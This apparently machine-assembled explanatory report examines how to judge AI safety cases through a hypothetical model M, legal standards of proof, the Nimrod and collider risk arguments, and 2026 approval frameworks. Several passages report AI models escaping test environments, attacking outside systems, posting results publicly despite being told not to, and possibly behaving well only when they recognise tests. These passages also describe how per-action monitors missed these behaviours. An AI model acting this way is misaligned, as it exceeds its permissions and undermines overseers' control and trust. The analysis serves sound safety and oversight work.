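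The physicists had used over 16,000 neutrinos, and the German metrology institute had independently checked the link between the clocks at the two sites. But a badly connected optical cable delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, making the journey look shorter. A clock that ran slightly fast partly offset this error. After correcting both faults, Adam and colleagues found a difference of 6.5 nanoseconds from light's travel time, with a statistical margin of 7.4, which is consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

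They had measured the cable's delay in 2006 and again in 2007, by two methods, and got the same answer. But the fault appeared around August 2008 and lasted until December 2011, so it affected all the neutrino data in the same way. They dated the fault using natural particles that had passed through both their detector and its neighbour. Collecting more neutrinos would have narrowed the statistical margin around a wrong answer. M's developer could make the same mistake by checking the grader once and relying on that check after an update.

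The physicists also had a strong reason to keep looking, because established physics predicted no measurable difference from the speed of light. Nobody has such a reason when M passes its tests as the developer hoped. Ord and colleagues warn that someone who wants a particular answer while building a model is more likely to reach it. A signer could therefore ask the developer to look for faults in the testing as thoroughly after a pass as after a fail.

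The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows what can happen when people think they already know the answer. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe.

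BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the safety case "riddled with errors" and blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident.

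If the Nimrod's safety case would have been reassuring whether or not the aircraft was safe, its likelihood ratio was about 1, and it should not have raised anyone's confidence. Its cost and the outside adviser don't change that. Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but the safety case was supposed to find dangers that had not yet caused an accident. Haddon-Cave examined this safety case because the aircraft crashed, so it doesn't show how common such bad cases are. Still, the person signing off on M has a reason to ask those who wrote its safety case what finding would have made them advise against release.

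### Limiting the damage from a flaw

The more damage a flaw could do, the more reliable M's safety argument has to be. In the table, M's total risk is fixed at 1 in 10,000, and the risk if the argument is sound is again assumed to be 1 in 100,000.

| Chance of an attack if the argument is flawed | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw | Required chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.009% | 99.991% |
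| 10% | 0.09% | 99.91% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100% | None |

In most of the table, if a flaw in the safety argument is ten times less likely to lead to an attack, the signer can accept ten times the chance of a flaw. In the last row, M meets the limit even if its safety argument is worthless. Confident experts are often wrong, so being 91% sure that the argument is sound is a much more realistic aim than being 99.991% sure. A developer who can't improve the argument may still be able to release M to a few vetted users first, watch how they use it, and be ready to withdraw it.

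OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in the company's chat system. The model got around the restrictions on its environment, where earlier models had given up, and also posted the results on a public website.

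The tests were based on an inadequate understanding of how the model would behave over long tasks. Many of the controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to an unacceptable result. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that reviews the whole series of actions. When it recreated a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

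The flaw in the tests did little harm because access was limited and OpenAI was watching. Withdrawing a model can't undo everything, though. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This hardly mattered because the method was a way to train small language models faster. A developer couldn't take back instructions for a weapon, so a limited release of M would need safeguards that stop a dangerous answer before a user sees it.

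The breach of Hugging Face was much more harmful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with fewer safeguards than its public products have. That was reasonable only if the test environment was cut off from the internet, but the agents found ways out and attacked other companies' systems. Because the company had relaxed the other safeguards, wrongly believing that the environment was isolated could do a lot of damage. Some of Anthropic's models also attacked outside systems during security tests.

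In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the company rebuilt the internal service that the agents had misused and resumed testing, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem didn't realise how significant the earlier warning signs were.

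So people inside the company had already seen a defeater for the claim that the environment was isolated, but nobody revised the argument for continuing the tests. They also seem to have trusted the environment too much after the repair. The repair closed one known way out, but finding that way out was evidence that there might be others. M's signer should know who would tell her about such a discovery after she has signed, and whether it would reopen her decision.

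OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls that should prevent a single breach from giving access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. It estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run it. The new controls should reduce the damage when an assumption fails, but OpenAI still needs to show that they wouldn't fail for the same reason as the original safeguard.

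### Whether the correction inflates every risk

One objection is that this method could make anything look dangerous. Any argument that dropping a pencil is safe could be flawed, so there is always some chance that dropping it will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out.

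That reply doesn't apply to M, since there is an obvious way for M to cause deaths and there are people who would want to use it for that. But the reply does show that the chance of harm given a flaw depends on the case. Even if the safety argument for a spelling checker were flawed, the chance of the checker enabling a mass killing would be practically zero, so a 5% chance of a flaw adds almost nothing to the risk.

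Ord and colleagues' main example, the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, is harder to judge. A collider might, for instance, create a black hole or a form of matter that converts everything it touches. A safety analysis of an American collider put the probability of such a conversion below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps to reach this figure, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

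The safety argument for that collider did contain a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars, but if they had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years.

Ord and colleagues asked how low the risk from the larger collider at CERN would have to be to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths (the probability of the disaster multiplied by a world population of 6.5 billion), then the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious error, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to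 assume a chance that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

The calculation is correct, but it is weak support for delaying the collider. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea how probable a disaster would be if the argument were flawed. That makes it hard to claim this probability is below 0.15%, but it gives no reason to think it is higher. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the earlier argument, their new upper limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, far lower than the original figure.

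Extreme confidence in safety is no better founded. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a major safety analysis of the CERN collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. For the overall risk to be that low, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰. The argument's very small estimate can't by itself establish this.

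### Whether the figures are guesses

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about humanity's long-term future. Some say that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. Critics reply that 1% is a high probability for an implausible claim, and that whoever proposes it should provide evidence. Anyone can invent countless scenarios with huge stakes, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. By the same reasoning, M's signer shouldn't assume a 1% chance of an attack given a flaw just because 1% sounds modest.

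She can improve the estimate by asking what she would believe without the argument. Before she saw any tests, she was 75% confident in M's safety claim. If a flaw made the whole argument worthless, she should return to that figure, which leaves a 25% chance that the claim is false. With 1 false claim in 50 leading to an attack, the chance of an attack given a flaw is 0.5%. The total risk is then about 2.6 in 10,000, half the earlier result but still above the limit. With a 5% chance of a flaw, M meets the limit only if she would have been at least about 91% confident in its safety claim without the argument.

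These figures and the 1 in 50 are judgments. But a signer who takes the developer's 1 in 100,000 at face value is assuming that the chance of a flaw or the harm from one is practically zero, and that judgment is harder to defend.

Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that, in general, more uncertainty could also mean the risk is lower than the report claims, but when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, uncertainty should lower extremely high estimates. If a test seemed to prove with 99.999% certainty that M was dangerous, the possibility of a faulty test should lower that figure, just as the possibility of faulty equipment should have lowered confidence that neutrinos had travelled faster than light.

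Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument might be wrong. In their example, even a 90% chance that readers should take the report's figure at face value leaves the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate. M's figures are less extreme, so the same doubt could change the decision. If the signer gave 10% weight to the corrected risk of 5 in 10,000 and 90% to the developer's 1 in 100,000, the average would be 0.6 in 10,000, and M would pass. But the signer would need a reason to give the corrected risk so little weight. The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so any serious doubt must be about the numbers she puts into it.

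### Adding an independent argument

Ord and colleagues argue that although any new argument may be flawed too, the chance that all the arguments are flawed at once can become very small. They give the CERN analysis of black holes as a good example. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would quickly evaporate. If those theories are wrong, a black hole would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous in the collider yet harmless when produced by natural collisions. Current physics suggests that a black hole that didn't evaporate couldn't do so. If that is also wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

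A second argument would help M a great deal if it were independent of the first. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. With a 1% chance of an attack if both are flawed, the total risk is about 0.35 in 10,000, well within the limit.

The two arguments can be partly dependent, as long as the chance that both are flawed is below about 0.9%. The second must therefore hold up in at least 82% of the cases where the first fails. A cause of failure that both share, such as the same list of threats, can easily prevent this. If it makes both arguments fail 2% of the time, the total risk is above 2 in 10,000.

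Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that others reach the same estimate using different theories and models. They also suggest splitting the assessors into two teams that criticize each other's work over several rounds, with one trying to estimate the risk objectively and the other trying to show that the danger is real.

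## Standards of justification other than a number

Probably no one can show 99.99% confidence in M's safety claim before release. Courts have a similar problem, because a jury can't measure the probability that a defendant is guilty. They use standards of proof expressed in words, even when they send people to prison for life, and M's signer might hope to do the same.

### Standards of proof in court

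American courts have three main standards of proof. In most civil suits, a claim needs a preponderance of the evidence, which means it must be more likely true than false. Some decisions, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, need clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Judges rarely give juries a number for these standards, but some have given one in surveys. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein published the answers of his colleagues on a federal court in New York. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) reported a larger survey of federal judges.

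| Standard | Weinstein's colleagues | McCauliff's average |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Just over 50% | About 55% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 60 to 75% | About 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 76 to 95% | About 90% |

M's signer was 90% confident that M was safe after the red team tested it for two weeks and found no problems. That confidence meets the average judge's threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the red team's exercise alone would have been enough to prove M safe by that standard.

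The figure suits criminal trials because of how much worse a wrong conviction is than a wrong acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, a jury should convict at 10/11, or about 91%. For M, the corresponding ratio was 9,999. A signer who uses the courts' phrase as judges do therefore applies a standard about a thousand times too lenient.

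### Two puzzles about probability

Philosophers have also asked whether a standard of proof is a probability at all. L. J. Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) raised two famous difficulties for the view that it is.

Treating the civil standard of proof as a probability above 50% creates the conjunction problem. Suppose someone suing for damages has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If each is 70% probable and they are independent, both meet the standard, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. A court that checks them one at a time would award damages on a claim that is probably false.

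A sign-off can go wrong in the same way. Seven department heads might each approve one part of M's safety case with 90% confidence, and so be sure beyond reasonable doubt. If the parts are independent, the chance that all seven are right is 48%, so the case as a whole is more likely wrong than right.

Cohen's other puzzle is the gatecrasher. A rodeo sells 499 tickets, but the organisers count 1,000 people in the seats. They sue one spectator, knowing only that he was there. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which is enough to win a civil case if only probability matters. But most people think he should win. By the same argument, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and collect from each of them, including the 499 who paid.

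Suppose companies had already released 10,000 models much like M, and exactly one had a gap in its safeguards. M's developer runs no tests and sends the signer only this record. Her confidence in M's safeguards should apparently be 99.99%, which meets her requirement, whereas the tests in M's evaluation pipeline gave her only 99.4%. (All these figures are illustrative.) Yet the record seems a strange basis for approving M, since the developer of the one unsafe model could have sent her the same record.

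Kaye (1979), in *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories*, replied that the organisers' failure to bring other evidence counts against them, since they could have looked for a ticket stub or a witness. Similarly, the signer should wonder why M's developer ran no tests. If developers of unsafe models are 20 times as likely as developers of safe ones to send a file without tests, her odds that M is safe fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 500 to 1. This explains only some of the unease, because the record would still seem inadequate even if testing had been impossible.

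### What the bare record lacks

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argued that courts want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. Suppose a spectator is accused of entering without paying. If a witness says she saw him climb the fence, his climbing it caused her testimony. The number of tickets sold to other people lacks this connection because nothing he did affected it.

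The record of 10,000 other models fails Thomson's condition because M had no part in producing it. The transcripts of M's own tests meet the condition, but only for the requests that somebody sent, so they have no causal connection to a threat that nobody listed. If M recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason, the transcripts are also weaker evidence about M's safeguards than they appear to be. Thomson's condition doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. The red team's search has a 32% chance of missing a real gap, yet it satisfies the condition as well as a much better search would.

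*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. For M, the question is whether M would have failed the evaluation if it had been unsafe.

Engineers have a numerical relative of this idea. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they describe is

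(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and b is its probability if the claim is false. The result is zero for worthless evidence and close to 1 for very strong evidence. For the red team's clean result, it is (0.96 − 0.32) / (0.96 + 0.32), or 0.5. For a pass from M's pipeline, it is about 0.9. The record of other models would read the same whether or not M was safe, so as a test of M, it scores zero.

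The pipeline's 0.9 is an average, though, so sensitivity is more useful when the signer asks about one kind of gap at a time. The pipeline would probably have caught a gap that the developer's list of threats covers, but not one outside the list.

Sensitivity can't be required for every approval. A signer can reasonably release a small spelling checker without testing it for help with weapons, even though she would also have released it if it could somehow give such help. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher base their case for sensitivity on incentives rather than on the value of knowledge for its own sake. If courts convicted people on statistics about a crowd, a member of the crowd would gain almost nothing by obeying the law. Likewise, if the signer approves models based on the industry's record, a developer gains almost nothing by making its own model safer.

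### Errors that need an explanation

*When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (Smith, 2018) bases a standard of proof on normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given the evidence, the claim being false would need more explanation than it being true. A reliable witness's testimony about who climbed a fence gives this kind of support, because if the witness was wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie. Long odds don't give the same support to the claim that a lottery ticket lost, because a win wouldn't need explaining.

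The industry's record gives no normic support to the claim that M is safe, because if M proved unsafe, it would be just another unlucky case. Much of M's test evidence provides no normic support either. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 requests has about a 5% chance of handling 30,000 requests without a failure, and bad luck is enough to explain such a result. A claim about M's design can provide normic support. If M ran on computers with no network connection and still reached the internet, that would need an explanation other than bad luck.

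But an error that needs an explanation may still be quite likely. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated, and investigators found an explanation. Smith's account also resolves the conjunction problem too easily, because it holds that if the evidence normically supports each of a hundred claims, it supports all of them together. The signer could then accept a hundred claims, each with a 1% chance of some abnormal error, although at least one is probably false. She can use Smith's question to find out what kind of evidence she has, but she still has to add up the chances of error.

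### Comparing explanations

Allen and Pardo (2019), in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics*, describe a trial as a contest between explanations. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation of the evidence wins. In a criminal case, the prosecution needs a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty, and there must be no plausible one on which he is innocent. This avoids multiplying separate elements, because the jury judges each story as a whole. (A story with many uncertain parts is still less probable than any one of them, so the jury has to remember that when it judges.)

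The developer explains M's clean results by saying that the safeguards work. The results could also be clean because the attackers were unskilled, M recognised the tests, or the grader missed the dangerous answers. If the signer only has to choose the best explanation, she may easily choose the developer's. Under the criminal version, she can't approve M until the developer has made each of the others implausible.

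This seems the most practical of the four accounts, because it gives the developer a list of work to do. But the signer has to decide which rival explanations are plausible, and she may dismiss one that has a 1% chance of being true, which can be too high a risk at M's stakes. The comparison also includes only the explanations that somebody has thought of.

### Whether only error rates matter

Some philosophers think these accounts distract courts from accuracy. Papineau (2019), in *The Disvalue of Knowledge*, argues that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence. Applied to sign-offs, the objection is that anyone who approves many models should care only about how often those approvals are wrong.

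Suppose one policy approves models based on a record that is wrong once in 10,000 approvals, and another relies on individual tests that are wrong once in 200. Over 10,000 approvals, the first policy would release 1 unsafe model and the second would release 50. The individual tests may have the right causal connection to the model, but that would not help the victims of an attack.

Another difference is that the spectator in the gatecrasher case can complain that the court is punishing him for other people's conduct. A developer that loses a sale has a much weaker complaint, and nobody needs to be fair to M. So if the error rates are known and will stay the same, the objection seems right, and the signer should use the policy that releases fewer unsafe models.

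Neither condition holds for frontier models, because no such record exists and the error rate would change once developers knew that approval no longer depended on their own model. Asking whether an evaluation would have detected an unsafe M is therefore one of the few ways to check an assumed error rate. The signer can also use a record and individual tests together, so she rarely has to choose between them.

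### Counting the doubts removed

Cohen proposed replacing ordinary probability in court with a kind he called Baconian, after the philosopher Francis Bacon. Bacon suggested in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024). This method is called eliminative induction.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, applied eliminative induction to safety arguments. Reasons to doubt an argument are called defeaters, and confidence grows as engineers remove them. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the "absence of doubt". According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), the result is written as x|y, where engineers have resolved x of the y defeaters. If M's developer lists ten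 defeaters and resolves eight, the score is 8|10.

The method doesn't specify how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and the score can mislead. If a challenger finds five more serious doubts about M, the score drops to 8|15, even though the file is now a more complete account of the doubts. A team that lists only three trivial doubts and answers them all gets a perfect 3|3. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks developers to record why they raised or dismissed each one.

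Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer seems to depend on whether the signer had already allowed for the doubt. Grading errors accounted for 1 of the roughly 5 percentage points in M's false-pass rate. If the signer had counted that point, proof that the grader is perfect would raise the value of a pass from about 20 to about 25. If she had never thought about the grader, she would have started at 25, and should drop to 20 when someone raises the doubt and return to 25 when the developer removes it.

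### No doubt that would change the decision

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes a stricter standard from the theory of knowledge. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a woman who looks at a clock and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but the belief is true only by luck. Learning that the clock had stopped would have removed her reason for believing it.

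A justified belief is indefeasible if no new information would make someone withdraw it. Nobody can be certain of that, so Rushby's practical version requires only that the reviewers can't imagine any such information. Assurance 2.0, the method he and Bloomfield developed, uses this standard to test whether a safety case is finished. Some remaining doubts are acceptable if the developer has identified them and is confident they would not change the decision.

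The test affects how developers write each step of the argument. In many safety cases, the smaller claims only strongly suggest the larger one. Rushby wants them to imply it, because otherwise there may be a defeater that the argument doesn't address. If M's developer argues that M is safe because it is safe against threats one to twelve, the developer must also claim that no other threats matter, and support that claim with evidence.

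One objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby answers that engineers can look for hazards with well-tested methods, then assess how thorough the search was. Stating the assumption openly ("this is where we make our stand") is also better than leaving it out, because reviewers can see what to challenge. But M's developer would still need evidence to show that its list of threats is complete.

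Rushby acknowledges a limit of this kind. The method requires people to know and list the possibilities. He says they can do this for conventional aircraft at the design stage, but machine learning and unpredictable surroundings make it harder. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, but nobody has that understanding of a frontier model.

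Even a successful case may be worth less than M's signer needs. Rushby's example of the confidence that a sound case might justify is 90% that the software has no faults. If c is this confidence, and q is the chance of failure per use when there is a fault, the chance of getting through n uses without a failure is

c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

For large n, the second part shrinks towards zero, leaving 90%. Aviation relies on operating experience to raise this figure. If the software has already survived at least a tenth of the uses in question, the chance that it survives the rest is well above 90%, even under the most pessimistic assumptions about q.

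M has no such experience before release. If confidence in its safety claim is 90%, and 1 in 50 false claims leads to an attack, the risk of an attack is 1 in 500, which is twenty times the limit.

Rushby also suggests justifying the 90% with the track record of similar methods. He notes that no civil aircraft is known to have had a catastrophic failure caused by software approved at the strictest level of the aviation standard DO-178. He attributes the Boeing 737 Max crashes to faulty requirements, which a different standard covers. So even a standard expressed in words needs a record of how often judgments made under it are correct, and no such record exists for AI.

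### A defeater from start to finish

Suppose M's developer reports that an AI grader marked all of M's 30,000 answers as safe, and infers that M gave no dangerous ones. A reviewer writes next to this step, "I'm not sure about the grader." Under Assurance 2.0, even a doubt this vague makes the step unsupported until someone resolves it. Every claim that depends on the step also becomes unsupported, including the claim that M is safe.

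The reviewer then makes the doubt specific: the grader may call an answer safe if the dangerous part follows a warning. This is an undercutting defeater, since it attacks the inference without asserting that M is unsafe. (A rebutting defeater would be an actual dangerous answer. An undermining one would question the evidence itself, for example by suggesting that the 30,000 answers came from another model.)

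Next, the developer records the reasons for the doubt, the assumption behind the original step and how much harm an error could do. Here, the developer had checked the grader only on M's predecessor, which gave short refusals, while M writes long answers full of warnings. The developer had assumed that the two models' answers were similar. If that assumption is wrong, the grader could have missed every dangerous answer.

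To investigate, specialists write 200 answers that give a warning and then dangerous help. The grader marks 70 of them as safe. This sustains the defeater, so the developer must change the argument. The developer builds a better grader, runs it on the stored transcripts, and finds three dangerous answers. These rebut the claim that M gave none, so the developer also has to repair M's filters and test the new version on fresh requests.

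Suppose that run is clean, and the reviewer then asks whether the new grader merely learned the specialists' 200 examples. An outside group writes 300 more, and the grader catches 297. If the three misses have nothing in common, they barely affect the upper limit on M's failure rate, and the developer can mark the original defeater as addressed and list the grader's 1% miss rate as a residual doubt. If all three involve the same laboratory technique, the developer has a new defeater to investigate.

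Bloomfield and Rushby classify residual doubts by how much risk they carry. A significant doubt is unacceptable, so the developer has to remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many together may not be. M's signer therefore needs the whole list, because twenty teams could each leave her one minor doubt without noticing the total.

### What safety cases for frontier AI leave out

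Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers do most of their work on safety cases after the model is finished, which is when the defeater about M's grader came up. In established practice, the case rests on a risk management process. Engineers identify hazards, assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest. They keep a log of each hazard and who is dealing with it.

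AI developers do some of this, but Feakins and colleagues find several parts missing or underdeveloped:

- There is no agreement on which hazards belong in the case. Some definitions count only thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so it is unclear when a known fault, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal, becomes a hazard.
- Developers seldom treat choices about training data or model design as part of the safety argument, though such choices can prevent a danger that filters can only reduce.
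- Residual risk needs an owner. In other industries, a named duty holder decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.
- AI has few industry standards from which a developer could derive specific safety requirements. British offshore oil and gas operators, by contrast, have had regulations on safety cases since 1992.

They also criticise proposals to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another. Without the underlying process, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", where the document only serves to approve a decision already made.

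This criticism raises questions about M that no one can answer from a test score. Did the developer consider removing dangerous biology from the training data? Who accepted the risk that remained, and what would it have taken to reduce it further? If the developer can't answer, the signer is relying almost entirely on checks at the end of development having found nothing wrong.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on catastrophes. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to have infinite severity, and suggest that Britain's test of gross disproportion eases the problem, because it lets an operator stop reducing a risk when the cost of doing so would far outweigh the benefit. But if the harm counts as infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate. The developer still has to assign the loss a finite value, as M's signer did when she chose a ratio of 9,999.

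### Confirmation bias and challengers

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*, since safety engineering is valuable because it finds hazards.

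Supporters of safety cases largely accept that confirmation bias is a problem, and Rushby calls it the main objection to safety cases. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer aims to show that the system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. For instance, a developer might test for a dangerous ability with an unusually hard task, then cite the model's failure as evidence of safety.

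To offset the bias of a team arguing that its own system is safe, Barrett and colleagues propose having people try to show that the argument fails. The team that writes the safety case first attacks it in regular sessions, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Experts from elsewhere in the company, who had no part in writing it, then look for more defeaters, and finally outsiders do the same. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, a discovery that one person involved attributed partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

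A trial has safeguards that a review of M may lack. Prosecutors in many countries have to disclose evidence that helps the defence, and a judge who works for neither side runs the trial. M's challengers may see only what the developer shows them, get two weeks to read a case that took a year to write, and hope the developer will hire them again. Opposite biases don't cancel out if one side has most of the information. The Nimrod's safety case was full of errors even though it had an independent adviser.

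Assurance 2.0 allows an argument closer to Leveson's, in which the developer states that the system is unsafe and then tries to refute that statement. But if the developer's own staff do this, they still want the refutation to succeed, so the change of wording does little by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby add that outside reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally, so they also want developers to look for defeaters throughout the work.

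The signer can test how well the challengers find flaws. Before the review, someone outside the writing team could plant 20 realistic flaws in a copy of M's safety case. If the challengers find 19, their failure to find any other serious flaw is fairly good evidence that there isn't one. If they find only 6, their approval is weak evidence that the safety case is sound. The test would show how much of the developer's bias the review is likely to correct, though it wouldn't remove that bias.

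### Who has to prove what

Challengers also need to know how much they have to prove. Lawyers distinguish the burden of persuading the court from the burden of bringing enough evidence to raise an issue. In England, a defendant who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

A criminal court presumes innocence because a wrong conviction is worse than a wrong acquittal. Wrongly approving M is worse than wrongly rejecting it, so the presumption should be against release unless the developer proves its case. The standards differ in how much they require of the developer and of those who doubt its case.

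| Standard | What the developer must prove | What a doubter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | M is more likely safe than not | Bring enough evidence to tip the balance |
| Clear and convincing evidence | M is much more likely safe than not | Make the case for M less than clear |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt about M remains | Raise one reasonable doubt |
| Causal link | The evidence comes from M's own behaviour | Point to a threat with no such evidence |
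| Sensitivity | The evaluation would have failed an unsafe M | Describe an unsafe M that would pass |
| Normic support | An error would need a special explanation | Show that bad luck would be enough |
| Comparison of explanations | No plausible unsafe explanation remains | Offer a plausible one |
| Error rates | Approvals made this way are rarely wrong | Show that the record doesn't apply to M |
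| Eliminative induction | It has removed the listed doubts | Add doubts to the list |
| Indefeasibility | No remaining doubt would change the decision | Raise a credible doubt, which stands until answered |

The developer should do most of the work partly because it has the model, the test results and the staff. An outsider can often describe how an unsafe M might pass, but can't check whether it did. If outsiders had to prove that M was unsafe, the developer could improve its chances of approval by telling them less.

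A burden this heavy could let critics delay a release indefinitely by inventing doubts. Rushby replies that a well-kept record of defeaters prevents this, because reviewers can quickly dismiss an objection that the developer has already answered. This works for repeated objections, but the signer still has to decide whether a new one is credible enough to stop the release. Given the stakes with M, a doubt with a 1% chance of being right can be enough to stop it.

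## How frontier models are approved in 2026

The table below lists published standards that companies and governments already use. None of them gives a figure for how confident M's signer needs to be, so the table has no column for it. The standards describe acceptable risk in words, and the numbers they do contain mostly measure the size of a harm or the time until the next review.

| Approval | What the approver accepts | Wording | Who decides | Who checks | What reopens the decision |
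|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, continuing a training run | The run can safely go on | Ideally a "safety case" | Research lead, head of safety, chief scientist | Colleagues who record dissents | Misalignment incidents, depending on severity |
| OpenAI, release | The safeguards match the model's abilities | "Sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | New evidence |
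| OpenAI, under EU and Californian rules | The remaining risk is acceptable | "Within acceptable levels" | The company, advised by the same group | For the EU, the board of its Irish subsidiary | Anything that undermines the justification, plus a six-monthly check |
| Anthropic, on biological and chemical weapons | Small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | "Strong argument" | Company leaders, several of whom have a veto | Outside reviewers, in some circumstances | A new model, or the next risk report |
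| US government, before release | Cyber risk is tolerable | Not published | The administration | Not published | Not published |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous ability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open new ones. A model with a High ability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one with a Critical ability needs them during development too. The announcement doesn't define how small the remaining risk has to be. The wording may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

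OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. M's safety claim would exclude most of these, because it concerns only attacks that kill more than 1,000 people. For most kinds of risk, OpenAI estimates both the probability and the severity of harm, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability. The company uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

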